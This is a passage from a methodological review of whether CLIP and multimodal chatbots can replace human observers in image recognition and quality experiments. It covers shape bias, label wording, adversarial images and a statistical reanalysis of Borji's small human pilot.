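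CLIP can choose from the same list of labels as people, and researchers also use it to check edited images. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) describes a method for removing an artist's style from generated pictures, and uses CLIP to test whether the objects "remain recognizable". An object passes if its name or a listed synonym is among CLIP's top eight answers. This makes sense for pictures with several objects, but the test is stricter when the list of labels is longer. A random order would put the right label in the top eight half the time with 16 labels and 0.8% of the time with 1,000.

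CLIP's scores measure different things depending on the texts it compares with a picture. CLIP-IQA, for example, scores a picture's quality by comparing it with opposite texts such as "good photo" and "bad photo". Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, found rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.70 between these scores and human opinion on four sets of pictures. A paper that uses CLIP in place of people but doesn't report the texts therefore leaves out an essential detail.

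### GPT-4o as a judge of altered pictures

A chatbot can be given almost the same instructions as human observers. Fazlija and colleagues turned the *SCOOTER* instructions into a prompt and asked GPT-4o to rate every picture on the same scale. Judging up to 2,966 altered pictures cost about $4.90. A human study of one attack cost about £215 ($293), including payments to people who failed the checks. That is about 60 times as much for only 5,000 ratings, half of them of unaltered pictures.

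GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the original photographs. The table compares its ratings with people's. The middle columns show how many points higher the originals scored than the altered pictures, and the last column shows how many altered pictures GPT-4o rated as modified (below zero).

| Attack | People | GPT-4o | Altered pictures flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2.72 | 3.31 | 94.7% |
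| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 | 90.2% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 | 88.7% |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 | 89.1% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 | 29.5% |

GPT-4o consistently flagged pictures altered by four attacks, but missed more than a third of those from ACA and most of those from AdvPP. People's average rating of the AdvPP pictures was −0.52, on the modified side of the scale, while GPT-4o's was +0.50.

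GPT-4o's average ratings agree with people's better than the last column suggests. When its ratings of the attacked pictures are compared with its own ratings of the originals, GPT-4o ranks the attacks in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.83). Its gap for AdvPP is also far larger than 0.2. A researcher who compares average ratings would judge all six attacks correctly, but one who counts flagged pictures could conclude that most AdvPP pictures look real. Six attacks are too few to show that the averages can be trusted in general.

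Fazlija and colleagues call GPT-4o a preliminary screen and its ratings a rough first approximation. If GPT-4o flags nearly every picture, people will probably notice the changes too, and the researcher can improve the attack before paying for a human study. If it passes most of them, the changes may still be obvious to people, as AdvPP's were. It is least reliable for the subtlest attacks, the ones most likely to be described as invisible. And because GPT-4o is never asked what the picture shows, it could not replace people in a recognition test even if its ratings matched theirs perfectly.

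### Chatbots that name distortions

In *DistortBench*, observers name the distortion in a photograph instead of the object. The test applies 27 distortions at five strengths to 100 photographs, which makes 13,500 questions. Each question offers four answers that combine a type and a strength, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3". The majority vote of three people with experience in imaging scored 65.7%. The best of the 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%.

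That small human lead depends on how ties are counted. On 23 of the 256 pictures in the human test, all three people chose different answers, and the 65.7% figure excludes these pictures. If they count as wrong, the majority's accuracy is 59.8%. If one of the three answers is picked at random, the accuracy is at most 62.8%. The best model is therefore about as accurate as people on this task.

Models and people with similar total scores can still make different errors. On pictures over-smoothed by noise removal, the models averaged 26.2%, barely above chance (25%). The human majority got 83.3% of these pictures right, though there were only a handful of them.

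Naming a distortion also tends to get easier as the distortion gets stronger, while naming the object gets harder. GPT-5.4's accuracy at naming distortions rose from 38.4% at the weakest level to 72.9% at the strongest, and the human majority's rose from 61.9% to 77.2%. An experimenter who used these scores in place of object recognition accuracy would get a psychometric curve that rises with distortion strength when it should fall.

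### Chatbots that judge image quality

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared six chatbots with 20 people who had judged pictures in a dark room on a calibrated screen. The pictures showed ten scenes, each processed by seven programs that fit a wide range of brightness onto an ordinary display. People and chatbots saw two versions of a scene at a time and chose which had more contrast, which was more colourful and which was better overall. The study then ranked the programs by these choices.

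The chatbots' agreement with the human ranking depended on the question. For colourfulness, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-VL reached a rank correlation of 0.93, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.11. For contrast, Gemini reached 0.79 and Claude 0.54. GPT-5.2 did best on overall preference, with 0.86. These figures are imprecise because each is based on only seven programs. The approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.86 is 0.3 to 0.98, so the order of the chatbots could easily change with other programs or scenes.

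Asking a chatbot the same question several times is a poor way to check whether it judges as people do. Claude changed its answer about contrast on only 1.9% of repeated comparisons, yet its contrast ranking matched the human ranking only moderately. Mehmood and colleagues consider chatbots suitable for rapid screening but not for replacing experiments with people.

*Lost in Read-out*, by Li and colleagues, reports a more specific bias. Compared with people, the five chatbots tested gave too much weight to colour and too little to sharpness. The researchers asked each chatbot about the quality of a picture and compared its scores for "good" and "poor" as the next word. The rank correlation with human opinion ranged from 0.50 to 0.81. A simple formula fitted to the responses of the chatbots' image encoders predicted human opinion much better, with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 on one set of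 photographs. The encoders therefore captured information about quality that the chatbots' answers didn't reflect. When a chatbot misjudges a blurred picture, its encoder may still have detected the blur.

A model that judged image quality perfectly would still not measure recognition. In the experiment by Mehmood and colleagues, the programs changed the colours and contrast of scenes that stayed clearly visible, so a chatbot could match every human preference without being shown a picture that was hard to recognise. A quality score also has no fixed relation to recognition accuracy. Noise may make two pictures look equally bad, even though people can name a large elephant in one but not a small bird in the other.

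*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports a similar problem in visual perception. Models that grouped the parts of a picture as people do on one task could differ sharply from people on another, so a single accuracy score is not enough to show that a model can replace a human viewer. A chatbot used in place of people in a recognition study should at least be given the same task, naming the object from the same list of labels.

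## How CLIP's recognition differs from a person's

To replace a human observer, CLIP has to recognise roughly the same pictures as people do. If it recognises pictures that people don't, the estimate of human accuracy is too high, and a model under test seems weaker relative to people than it is. If it fails on pictures that people recognise, the opposite errors occur.

### The evidence in CLIP's favour

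Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people in 2021. Only one was a CLIP model, with a ViT-B/32 vision transformer as its image encoder, and its errors were the most like people's. Its error consistency (κ) with people, averaged over the 17 sets of altered pictures, was 0.281, compared with 0.252 for the runner-up and 0.208 for ResNet-50. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2025, a CLIP-trained transformer again came first, though its interval overlapped that of the next model.

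CLIP's accuracy also followed human accuracy more closely than any other model's. That may explain part of its lead in κ, since two observers with very different accuracies can't have a high κ. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, correctly identified 82.9% of the altered pictures, compared with 70.8% for CLIP, but its κ was only 0.169.

People still agreed with each other far more than CLIP agreed with them. Klein and colleagues put the usual gap between human–human and human–model agreement at about 0.2. The median model in the 2021 study had a κ of 0.20 with people, so the κ between people should be near 0.4. CLIP's κ with people was roughly 70% of that.

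The average covers two groups of image sets with different results. Five of the sets contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. On these, more accurate models made errors more like people's, and CLIP did best among the models trained on large collections. On sketches, its errors matched people's almost as closely as people's errors matched each other's. On the other twelve sets, which include noise, low contrast and rotation, more accurate models did not make errors more like people's. The evidence for using CLIP in place of people is therefore stronger for blurred images than for noisy ones.

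In those five sets, texture is missing, weakened or misleading, so an observer has to rely on shape. CLIP does this more than standard classifiers do. The usual test uses the pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Researchers count only the answers that match either the shape or the texture, and calculate

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

CLIP relies on shape more than most models do, but much less than people do. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, found a stronger shape bias in CLIP models than in 127 classifiers trained without text. Their larger follow-up study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), measured a shape bias of 0.575 for CLIP with ViT-B/32 and 0.473 with ViT-B/16, which cuts pictures into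 smaller squares. In an earlier experiment with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, people named the shape in 77.5% of all pictures, so their shape bias must be at least 0.775.

CLIP can easily lose this property through further training. Training on ImageNet's labels lowered the two CLIP figures to 0.401 and 0.345. Training that still matched pictures with sentences hardly changed them (0.561 and 0.448), even though it used the same pictures. A researcher who tunes CLIP on labelled photographs before using it therefore can't rely on results for the original model.

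Shape bias alone doesn't make a model a good substitute for people either. In the 2021 study, training a ResNet-50 heavily against adversarial examples gave it a stronger shape bias than nearly all other models, and its κ with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240. But its accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, so it would have underestimated human accuracy even more.

### Different encoders and training data

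The 2021 result is for one CLIP model, and other CLIP models behave differently. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, and it did poorly on nearly every kind of distortion. To check whether better labels explained CLIP's performance, they had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels, but this made it no more robust. CLIP's resemblance to people seems to depend on combining a transformer with training on text.

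Training data matters at least as much. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP models that had the same ViT-B/16 encoder but were trained on different images. The models' average accuracy ranged from 43% to 70% on seven ImageNet-style test sets, and from 19% to 40% on severe distortions that depend on depth, such as fog that thickens with distance.

Tu and colleagues conclude that convolutional encoders withstand these depth-based distortions better than transformers. The advantage may be small, since a convolutional CLIP and a ViT-B/16 trained on the same two billion pictures scored 35% and 34% at the strongest level. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a finding by Bouguerra and colleagues that storing CLIP's weights less precisely always affects its reliability. A study that reports only "CLIP" as its substitute for people therefore leaves out the encoder, the training set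 and the numerical precision, any of which could change the result.

In their first study, Tu and colleagues also found that CLIP handles some changes better than others. They used ImageNet pictures labelled with how each differs from a typical example of its class, such as an unusual pose or colour. For each kind of difference, they compared a model's accuracy with the level they expected from its overall accuracy. CLIP models did better than other models on six of ten kinds, including unusual colour, texture and size, but worse on unusual poses and on objects only partly in view. Models trained on LAION handled unusual shapes better, while models trained on OpenAI's own collection handled unusual poses and backgrounds better.

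Tu and colleagues suspect that the random alterations used in training, such as cropping, improved performance on some differences and harmed it on others. They did not test people, so their results show only how CLIP compares with other models. But people with unlimited time recognised 98.9% of the rotated objects in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment. Using CLIP in place of people would probably underestimate human accuracy on pictures like those.

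Training on a distortion can greatly improve a model's accuracy on it, as further training on *LAION-C*'s distortions showed. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP's training pictures probably included greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but not many of their stranger distortions. CLIP may therefore do better than people on greyscale and low-contrast pictures largely because it was trained on similar ones, not because of how much of the object remains visible.

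Using CLIP in place of people can produce a large error even when the exact distortion is rare on the web. On Luminance Checkerboard, GPT-4o scored 27 points above the average person but 18 points below a CLIP-trained transformer. A researcher who used that transformer in place of people would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o performed much worse than people.

### Wording, ambiguous names and written words

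Tu and colleagues tested the same CLIP models with several sets of label sentences. For ViT-B/16, average accuracy was 57% with one sentence per class, 59% with the usual 80 and 60% with descriptions written by a language model. Differences of two or three points are small compared with most of the errors above, but large enough to reverse a small gap, so the experimenter should choose the wording before seeing the results.

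Individual class names can cause bigger problems. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for them systematically in a CLIP with ViT-B/16:

1. Split the vector that CLIP produces for each picture into thousands of components, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a watermark.
2. For each ImageNet class, measure how much every component normally contributes to the match between the class name and correct pictures.
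3. Find pictures of other things that match the name almost as well.
4. Flag any component that contributes far more to these matches than it normally does, and inspect its pictures by hand.

The search found four kinds of failure. The last column of the table shows the improvement in AUC from using fuller class descriptions and sentence templates together. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct picture matches the name better than a randomly chosen misleading one.

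| Source of the false match | Cases found | Change in AUC with fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| A word with several meanings | 76 | +0.151 |
| A compound noun | 78 | +0.055 |
| Written words in the picture | 21 | +0.117 |
| Irrelevant visual cues | 57 | −0.005 |

"Crane" belongs to the first kind, because CLIP matches pictures of the machine to the name of the bird, and "Egyptian cat" belongs to the second. The counts come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often CLIP goes wrong. Dreyer and colleagues found the same weaknesses in larger CLIP models, though those models did better.

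An ambiguous category name such as "crane" tends to lower CLIP's accuracy, and with it the estimate of human accuracy, because CLIP has only the text to go on. A person who has just named the icon of a bird knows which crane the experimenter means. The 16 everyday categories of the Tübingen experiments mostly avoid this problem.

Words in a picture can influence CLIP because it learned from captions, which probably often repeat words visible in the picture. The image encoder then learns to represent the writing as well as the object. Dreyer and colleagues found components that respond to image captions, watermarks and brand logos. Writing interfered more with recognition when they compared pictures with class names than when they trained a simple classifier on the same image vectors. They think comparing pictures with longer sentences helps because a short word in the picture then matches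 a smaller part of the text.

Writing in a picture can bias the estimate of human recognition in either direction. If a van carries the word "clock", CLIP may choose "clock" while people choose "truck", which makes the estimate too low. If a distortion hides a truck but leaves the word "truck" on it legible, CLIP may get the label right without recognising the object. People could read the word too, but the experimenter would no longer be measuring object recognition. The simplest precaution is to leave out pictures with legible writing.

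Fuller wording did not help with irrelevant visual cues. In a medical example, Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier on image vectors from a version of CLIP for skin photographs. Adding red to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other skin conditions from 68.1% to 82.8%. With equal numbers of both, overall accuracy would fall only from 74% to 71%. Comparing accuracy for each label would show an experimenter that the classifier had changed its label for one melanoma in five, which overall accuracy alone would hide.

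### Picture size

ViT-B/32 takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so pictures of other sizes must be resized. If people see a larger, noisy version, CLIP has the easier task because shrinking removes some of the noise, so it will tend to overestimate people's accuracy. A picture 32 pixels wide must be enlarged sevenfold, which adds no detail and produces a kind of blur that may be rare in CLIP's training pictures. This may have contributed to CLIP's low accuracy on the small, very noisy pictures in *BATCLIP*. CLIP is more likely to underestimate people's accuracy on pictures like these.

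Image size also affects which cues a model uses. Tu and colleagues compared pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet at two image sizes. With ViT-B/32, going from 224 to 384 pixels raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 83% to 85% but lowered shape bias from 0.45 to 0.33. Shape bias also fell in the other six pairs. Larger images contain more fine texture, and the models apparently learned to use it. The model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs may therefore be the worse substitute for human observers.

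*Edge Reliability Gap* tested for a similar effect in two small chatbots. One divides large pictures into tiles, and the other has an encoder with a fixed input size. Mild blurring lowered the accuracy of each by 3 percentage points on 100 pictures that both had got right without it. That sample is too small to rule out a difference of several points between them.

### Malformed objects and pictures of nothing

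Captions usually name what a picture shows and rarely mention that a hand has six fingers, so training on them gives CLIP little information about such defects. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, tested this on 953 paintings from 12 image generators. People had rated how well each painting followed its written instructions, considering content, style and visible defects. The researchers compared the average ratings with CLIP's cosine scores for the same paintings and instructions.

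Scores from nine versions of CLIP had correlations of 0.38 to 0.44 with people's average ratings, while different people's ratings correlated at about 0.7. The comparison may overstate how well CLIP agrees with people, because averaging removes some of the noise from the human ratings. One painting was made from instructions to show a fight between two knights. People marked it down for showing only one, but CLIP gave it a high score.

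People had also rated the paintings for deformities. Asperti and colleagues tried to predict these ratings from CLIP's image vectors with a linear formula, which explained almost none of the variation (R² near 0). This is only limited evidence that the vectors lack information about deformities, because fitting a formula with hundreds of inputs to 953 paintings can easily fail to find a pattern. But adding the deformity ratings to CLIP's scores raised the correlation with human judgement to between 0.45 and 0.50, so the scores did not reflect at least some of what people noticed.

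This matters little for a study of object recognition as long as people still call the deformed object a hand. It matters more when an alteration scrambles or removes parts until people no longer accept the label. CLIP may still match the remaining parts with the name, and using it in place of human observers would then overestimate their accuracy.

CLIP chooses a label even when the picture shows nothing, because it only ranks the labels in its list. Its cosine scores for such a picture can be only slightly lower than those for a natural one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that natural pictures typically score about 0.3 for a vague text such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. With long, detailed descriptions, the score for noise drops to about 0.17. A cut-off for rejecting noise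 that works for one set of sentences may therefore fail for another.

CLIP's guesses need not bias the estimate in a forced choice with equally common labels, because people have to guess too. They do bias it if people can answer "cannot tell" and the experimenter counts that as wrong. The bias is worse if some labels are more common than others. For example, if 30% of the pictures show dogs and CLIP labels every ruined picture "dog", it scores 30% without recognising anything.

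The probabilities CLIP assigns to its answers could in principle show when it is guessing. Tu and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature using a set of labelled pictures made these probabilities match CLIP's accuracy more closely, even on unfamiliar test sets. But the adjusted probabilities still estimate CLIP's accuracy rather than people's, so a person may be unable to recognise a picture for which CLIP's well-calibrated confidence is 95%.

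### Adversarial changes

An adversarial change can make CLIP fail almost completely while people notice little or nothing. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. In the task, an observer sees a reference picture and chooses which of two others resembles it more. People's choices served as the correct answers, and CLIP chose by comparing the pictures' vectors. The attacks changed each pixel value of the reference picture by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

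The table shows a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder and two versions of it trained further to resist such changes. NIGHTS contains computer-generated pictures, and BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions.

| Model | NIGHTS, original | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, original | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust training without labels | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
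| Robust training with labels | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Guessing would give 50% on this task, so 0% means that the attack reversed every correct answer. Even the robust versions score well below 50% on the attacked BAPPS pictures. Croce and colleagues didn't show the attacked pictures to people but assumed, plausibly, that such small changes wouldn't alter people's choices. If so, ordinary CLIP underestimates human performance on these pictures as much as any model could.

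Robust training also brought CLIP closer to human judgements on the original pictures. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses fine patterns that mean nothing to people and strengthens features such as shape. However, the robust versions were less accurate than ordinary CLIP at naming objects in unaltered pictures. A robust version is the better choice for judging similarity or for attacked pictures. It could be worse for recognition under ordinary blur or noise, but the experiment doesn't test that.

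CLIP can also fail in the opposite way, by giving high scores to images that look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues produced such images with a score of at least 0.6 for "a photo of a cat", about twice the typical score of a natural picture. A researcher who used CLIP's score in place of human observers would wrongly conclude that people can easily see the cat. Images with equally high scores also exist for a string of random letters.

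To find out how varied such images are, the study measured the number of independent directions in which they differ from one another. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, the measure is

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the variance is spread equally over k directions, d equals k. Natural pictures of cats, 32 pixels wide, have a d of about 10, while the images that CLIP scores highly for "cat" have a d of about 2,650, out of a possible 3,072. Part of that difference arises because the search for each image started from different random noise, much of which remained. The result still shows that high-scoring images lie close to a huge variety of meaningless ones.

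White noise's CLIP score of 0.25 suggests that blurring a photograph or adding random noise won't accidentally produce an image that CLIP recognises but people don't. The danger arises when someone optimises images for a high CLIP score, for example to generate pictures automatically, and then uses the same CLIP model to check that people would recognise them. Borji calculated label-keeping images for a different network, so CLIP may respond to them differently.

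### When CLIP and the tested model fail together

If CLIP and the tested model fail on the same pictures, the estimated gap is close to zero however well people do, so the two models' agreement is weak evidence about human recognition. Geirhos and colleagues measured how much networks' errors can overlap. The table gives the error consistency of a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks. All but the retrained ResNet-50 were trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

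| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painted styles | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Shape–texture conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, which uses only tiny patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 retrained on painted styles | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

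Networks of different designs trained on the same pictures usually made more similar errors than networks of the same design trained on different pictures. The retrained network's training pictures included painted styles, so its higher accuracy on those styles probably explains part of the 0.09. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that flexible networks all learn the same shortcuts from a given collection, such as a background that tends to appear with one class.

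CLIP was trained on different pictures from ImageNet's, which is an advantage when the tested model is an ImageNet classifier. The advantage shrinks when the tested model also learned from web pictures, and it can disappear when CLIP was used to build the model or prepare its data. Many chatbots use CLIP's image encoder. Some of the CommonPool models that Tu and colleagues tested were trained on pictures selected with CLIP, and LAION-400M was also filtered with CLIP.

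Image generators raise the same concern. In the study by Asperti and colleagues, CLIP matched 48.7% of the generated paintings with the style requested in the prompt, about the same as for real paintings (45.7%). But the researchers didn't find the generated styles convincing. They point out that many generators use CLIP in training or as a guide, so the agreement may reflect a shared bias. The percentages are also hard to compare directly because the two sets of paintings have different mixes of styles.

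An obvious reply is to use several unlike models in place of people. That helps to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Take pictures that people always recognise, and three models that each fail on 20% of them. If the failures are unrelated, the majority fails on only 10.4%. If all three share the same result on 60% of the pictures, which corresponds to a κ of 0.6 between any two of them, the majority fails on

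0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10.4% = 16.2%

Adding more models of this kind could never bring the figure below 12%, because they all share the failures in the first group.

Models can share mistakes even when their encoders differ. Tu and colleagues asked models to label computer-generated pictures by choosing from four options. The three wrong options were those that a particular model had rated most plausible. When ResNet-50 supplied them, a chatbot with CLIP's encoder and one with SigLIP, another encoder trained on pictures and text, both scored 92% on pictures with varied backgrounds. When CLIP supplied them, the CLIP chatbot scored 57% and the SigLIP chatbot 59%. Both chatbots used the same language model, which may account for some of the similarity, and people might have found these options harder too.

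A combination of models can also fail when someone optimises images against it. One similarity measure that Croce and colleagues tested combines three encoders, two from CLIP models and one trained without text. It agreed with people on 96.2% of the original NIGHTS pictures but only 0.5% of the attacked ones. The attack targeted all three encoders together, so the result doesn't show that an attack on one would defeat the others.

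Several different kinds of model are still better than one, mainly because their predictions can differ. If one model predicts 80% human accuracy and another predicts 45%, at least one is far off, and the experimenter knows to test people. Agreement is less informative because both models can be wrong in the same direction. On Luminance Checkerboard, the CLIP-trained transformer and the differently trained EVA-02 both scored more than 40 points above the average person.

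## A worked case: five people against three stand-ins

Borji's July 2026 study reports both human answers and the results of three stand-ins, so readers can see how well each stand-in predicted people's answers. The study uses label-keeping images, which are heavily altered but which one particular network still names correctly.

Borji introduced such images in 2022, using small pictures that included handwritten digits. He estimated human accuracy at 0% on altered digits that a network still labelled with 75% accuracy. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025), Nie, Zhang and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in a similar way and wrote that people can hardly classify the results. Borji later pointed out that neither paper measured human accuracy. Nie and colleagues tested three other networks, whose accuracy fell below 5% on heavily altered pictures. This is weak evidence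 about people, because the alterations were tailored to a different network.

### The pilot

The 2026 pilot used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The tested network was ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Its accuracy is 100% because Borji selected only pictures that it classified correctly.

Each picture appeared at 256 × 256 pixels, enlarged without smoothing, above ten label buttons and a "cannot tell" button. There was no practice and no time limit. The distortion level is the smallest pixel distance (L2) that Borji allowed between a picture and its original. Nobody saw the same photograph at two levels, or in both its altered and noisy versions.

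Five people made 260 judgements, or 52 each if their sessions were equally long. Of these, 40 were of unaltered pictures, 106 were of altered pictures (12 to 23 at each of six levels), and the remaining 114 were of matched-noise controls. Borji doesn't report the count for each noise level, but the average is 19.

All five people judged the same eight unaltered photographs, giving 40 judgements. They got 85% right, but a single photograph that all five got wrong would lower that figure by 12.5 points. The baseline is therefore less certain than one based on 40 independent judgements.

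Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used the same collection in a much larger study, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people, about 51 for each of the 10,000 test pictures. Participants trained first, the label positions varied, and an obvious picture appeared every 20 trials as an attention check. With so many answers per picture, Peterson and colleagues could measure which photographs people found ambiguous before anyone altered them, which isn't possible in a pilot with eight unaltered photographs.

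### What the stand-ins predicted

The second classifier is VGG-11, another convolutional network. Borji trained the edge classifier on edge maps. The CLIP model has a ViT-B/32 encoder and was trained on two billion captioned images from the web. Borji gives numerical accuracies for CLIP on CIFAR-10 at only two levels of alteration.

| Level | ResNet-18 | People | Second classifier | Edge classifier | CLIP |
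|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 93% | 60% | – |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 96.5% | 40% | – |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 80% | 19% | – |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 64% | 13% | 66% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 48.5% | 10.5% | 24% |

All three stand-ins correctly produce a positive gap, but so would any observer that makes mistakes, because the tested network is fixed at 100%.

The size of the gap is a harder test. At level 8, the gap is +63 points when measured with people, +36 with the second classifier, +34 with CLIP and +87 with the edge classifier. People got 7 of 19 pictures right at this level (95% Wilson interval: 19% to 59%). If the answers are roughly independent, even this small sample is enough to reject all three models' predictions.

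At level 16, people got 1 of 12 right (8%), with an interval of 1% to 35%. The second classifier is again too high, while CLIP and the edge classifier fall inside the interval. The edge classifier's score of 10.5% is close to people's, but that is no reason to trust it. It was already near chance (10%) at level 8, when people still recognised more than a third of the pictures, and it got 40% of the unaltered pictures wrong.

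Another way to compare the curves is to estimate where each crosses 50% by drawing straight lines between the measured levels. People cross it at about level 6.5, CLIP at about 11, the second classifier at about 15 and the edge classifier at about 1.3. A researcher relying on the second classifier would conclude that people tolerate more than twice as much alteration as they did in the pilot.

### Whether "cannot tell" explains the gap

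At level 16, people chose "cannot tell" on 83% of the pictures, and the scoring counts these answers as wrong. The stand-ins always had to pick a label. The rounded percentages match 1 correct answer, 1 wrong label and 10 "cannot tell" answers out of 12. Counting each "cannot tell" as one-tenth of a correct answer, the expected score for a blind guess, would raise human accuracy to 2 out of 12, or about 17%.

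The gap is then 83 points instead of 92, which is still large. Even if people had been right on half of the pictures they declined to label, they would have scored 50%, leaving a gap of 50 points. The correction matters more for the comparison with CLIP, whose 24% is only 7 points above the corrected human figure.

At level 8, people gave 7 correct answers, 5 wrong labels and 7 "cannot tell" responses. Giving the "cannot tell" responses chance credit raises human accuracy from 37% to 41%. If we assume, much more generously, that people would have done as well on the pictures they declined as on those they labelled (7 of 12 correct), their accuracy rises to 58%, still below the second classifier's 64% and CLIP's 66%. The 58% is very uncertain because there are so few answers, but the scoring rule alone probably doesn't account for the stand-ins' higher scores.

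### Altered pictures against matched noise

Borji also claims that the altered CIFAR-10 pictures stay more recognisable than pictures with random noise of the same pixel distance. If so, recognisability depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size. He suggests this is because part of the alteration serves to keep the network's answer correct, whereas random noise damages the picture indiscriminately.

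The second classifier and CLIP strongly support the claim. At level 8, CLIP gets 66% of the altered pictures right and 17% of the noisy ones, a difference of 49 points. The second classifier also does 49 points better on the altered pictures, whereas people do 7 points worse on them.

| Level | People, altered | People, noise | Advantage for altered | Second classifier, altered | Second classifier, noise | Advantage for altered |
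|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | +7 | 96.5% | 54% | +42.5 |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | +13 | 80% | 20% | +60 |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | −7 | 64% | 15% | +49 |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | +3 | 48.5% | 14.5% | +34 |

Borji's paper does not calculate intervals for these differences, but the printed accuracies allow a rough estimate. With 19 judgements in each condition, the standard error of people's difference at level 8 is

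√(0.37 × 0.63/19 + 0.44 × 0.56/19) = 0.16

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 31 points either way, so the interval runs from about −38 to +24. Because it includes zero, the pilot doesn't show whether people find the altered pictures easier or harder than the noisy ones. But the whole interval is well below the +49 found for both stand-ins.

The result at level 5 is similar. People's advantage is +13, with an interval of about −18 to +44, and the second classifier's +60 lies outside that interval.

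The stand-ins err in opposite directions on the two kinds of picture. At level 8, the second classifier is 27 points too high on the altered pictures and 29 points too low on the noisy ones, while CLIP is 29 points too high and 27 too low. For each model, these errors add up to 56 points when the two conditions are compared, so researchers can't count on a stand-in's errors to cancel in such a comparison.

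The errors on noise are more familiar. At level 2.5, people still get 81% of the noisy pictures right, while the second classifier gets only 54%. The convolutional networks of 2017 similarly failed under noise that hardly affected people. Much of the altered pictures' apparent readability therefore comes from the second classifier's difficulty with noise.

### How much the small sample weakens this

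These intervals assume that the judgements are independent and that there are exactly 19 per noise condition. The second assumption can't be quite right, because no whole number of correct answers out of 19 rounds to 50% or 44%. Eighteen judgements would fit both figures and would hardly change the intervals.

Correlated answers are a bigger problem. Each person gave about four answers per condition, and someone may be unusually good with noise. The judgements may also come from only a few photographs, in the worst case the same four for all five people in a condition. If differences between people account for 5% of the variation and differences between pictures for 20%, then by Owen's formula, the variance is about 1.9 times as large. The interval at level 8 then runs from about −51 to +36, which still excludes +49.

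For only five people, the multiplier should also be 2.78, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, rather than 1.96. With this multiplier and the worst case for shared pictures, the interval at level 8 extends to about +54 and no longer excludes the stand-ins. The result for any single level is therefore not secure.

Averaging over the four levels in the table gives a firmer result. People's advantage for altered pictures over noisy ones is +4 points, with an interval of about −9 to +17, while the second classifier's is +46. Doubling the width of the human interval, to roughly account for the shared pictures and the small number of people, gives −23 to +31. People may find altered pictures somewhat easier, but an advantage close to the second classifier's is very unlikely.

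The people and the stand-ins also labelled different samples of pictures. Borji used 200 photographs per network, while people saw a few at each level. If those few happened to be hard, human accuracy would come out too low, but the stand-ins' accuracy would not. Borji has released the pictures, so anyone with the participants' response logs could score VGG-11 and CLIP on the same pictures that people labelled, which would remove this problem without new participants.

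Borji is open about most of these limits. He describes the stand-ins as "proxies, not human data" and the pilot as a small-sample study with wide intervals. He also notes that the pilot found no statistically significant difference in recognition between altered and noisy pictures, and he calls the use of a stand-in for the main human curve the study's chief limitation. Yet he still uses the second classifier as the primary evidence that altered pictures are easier to recognise than noisy ones. That is hard to defend, because there are too few human answers to test for a small advantage but enough to cast serious doubt on the large one found with the classifier.

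### A correlation of 0.999

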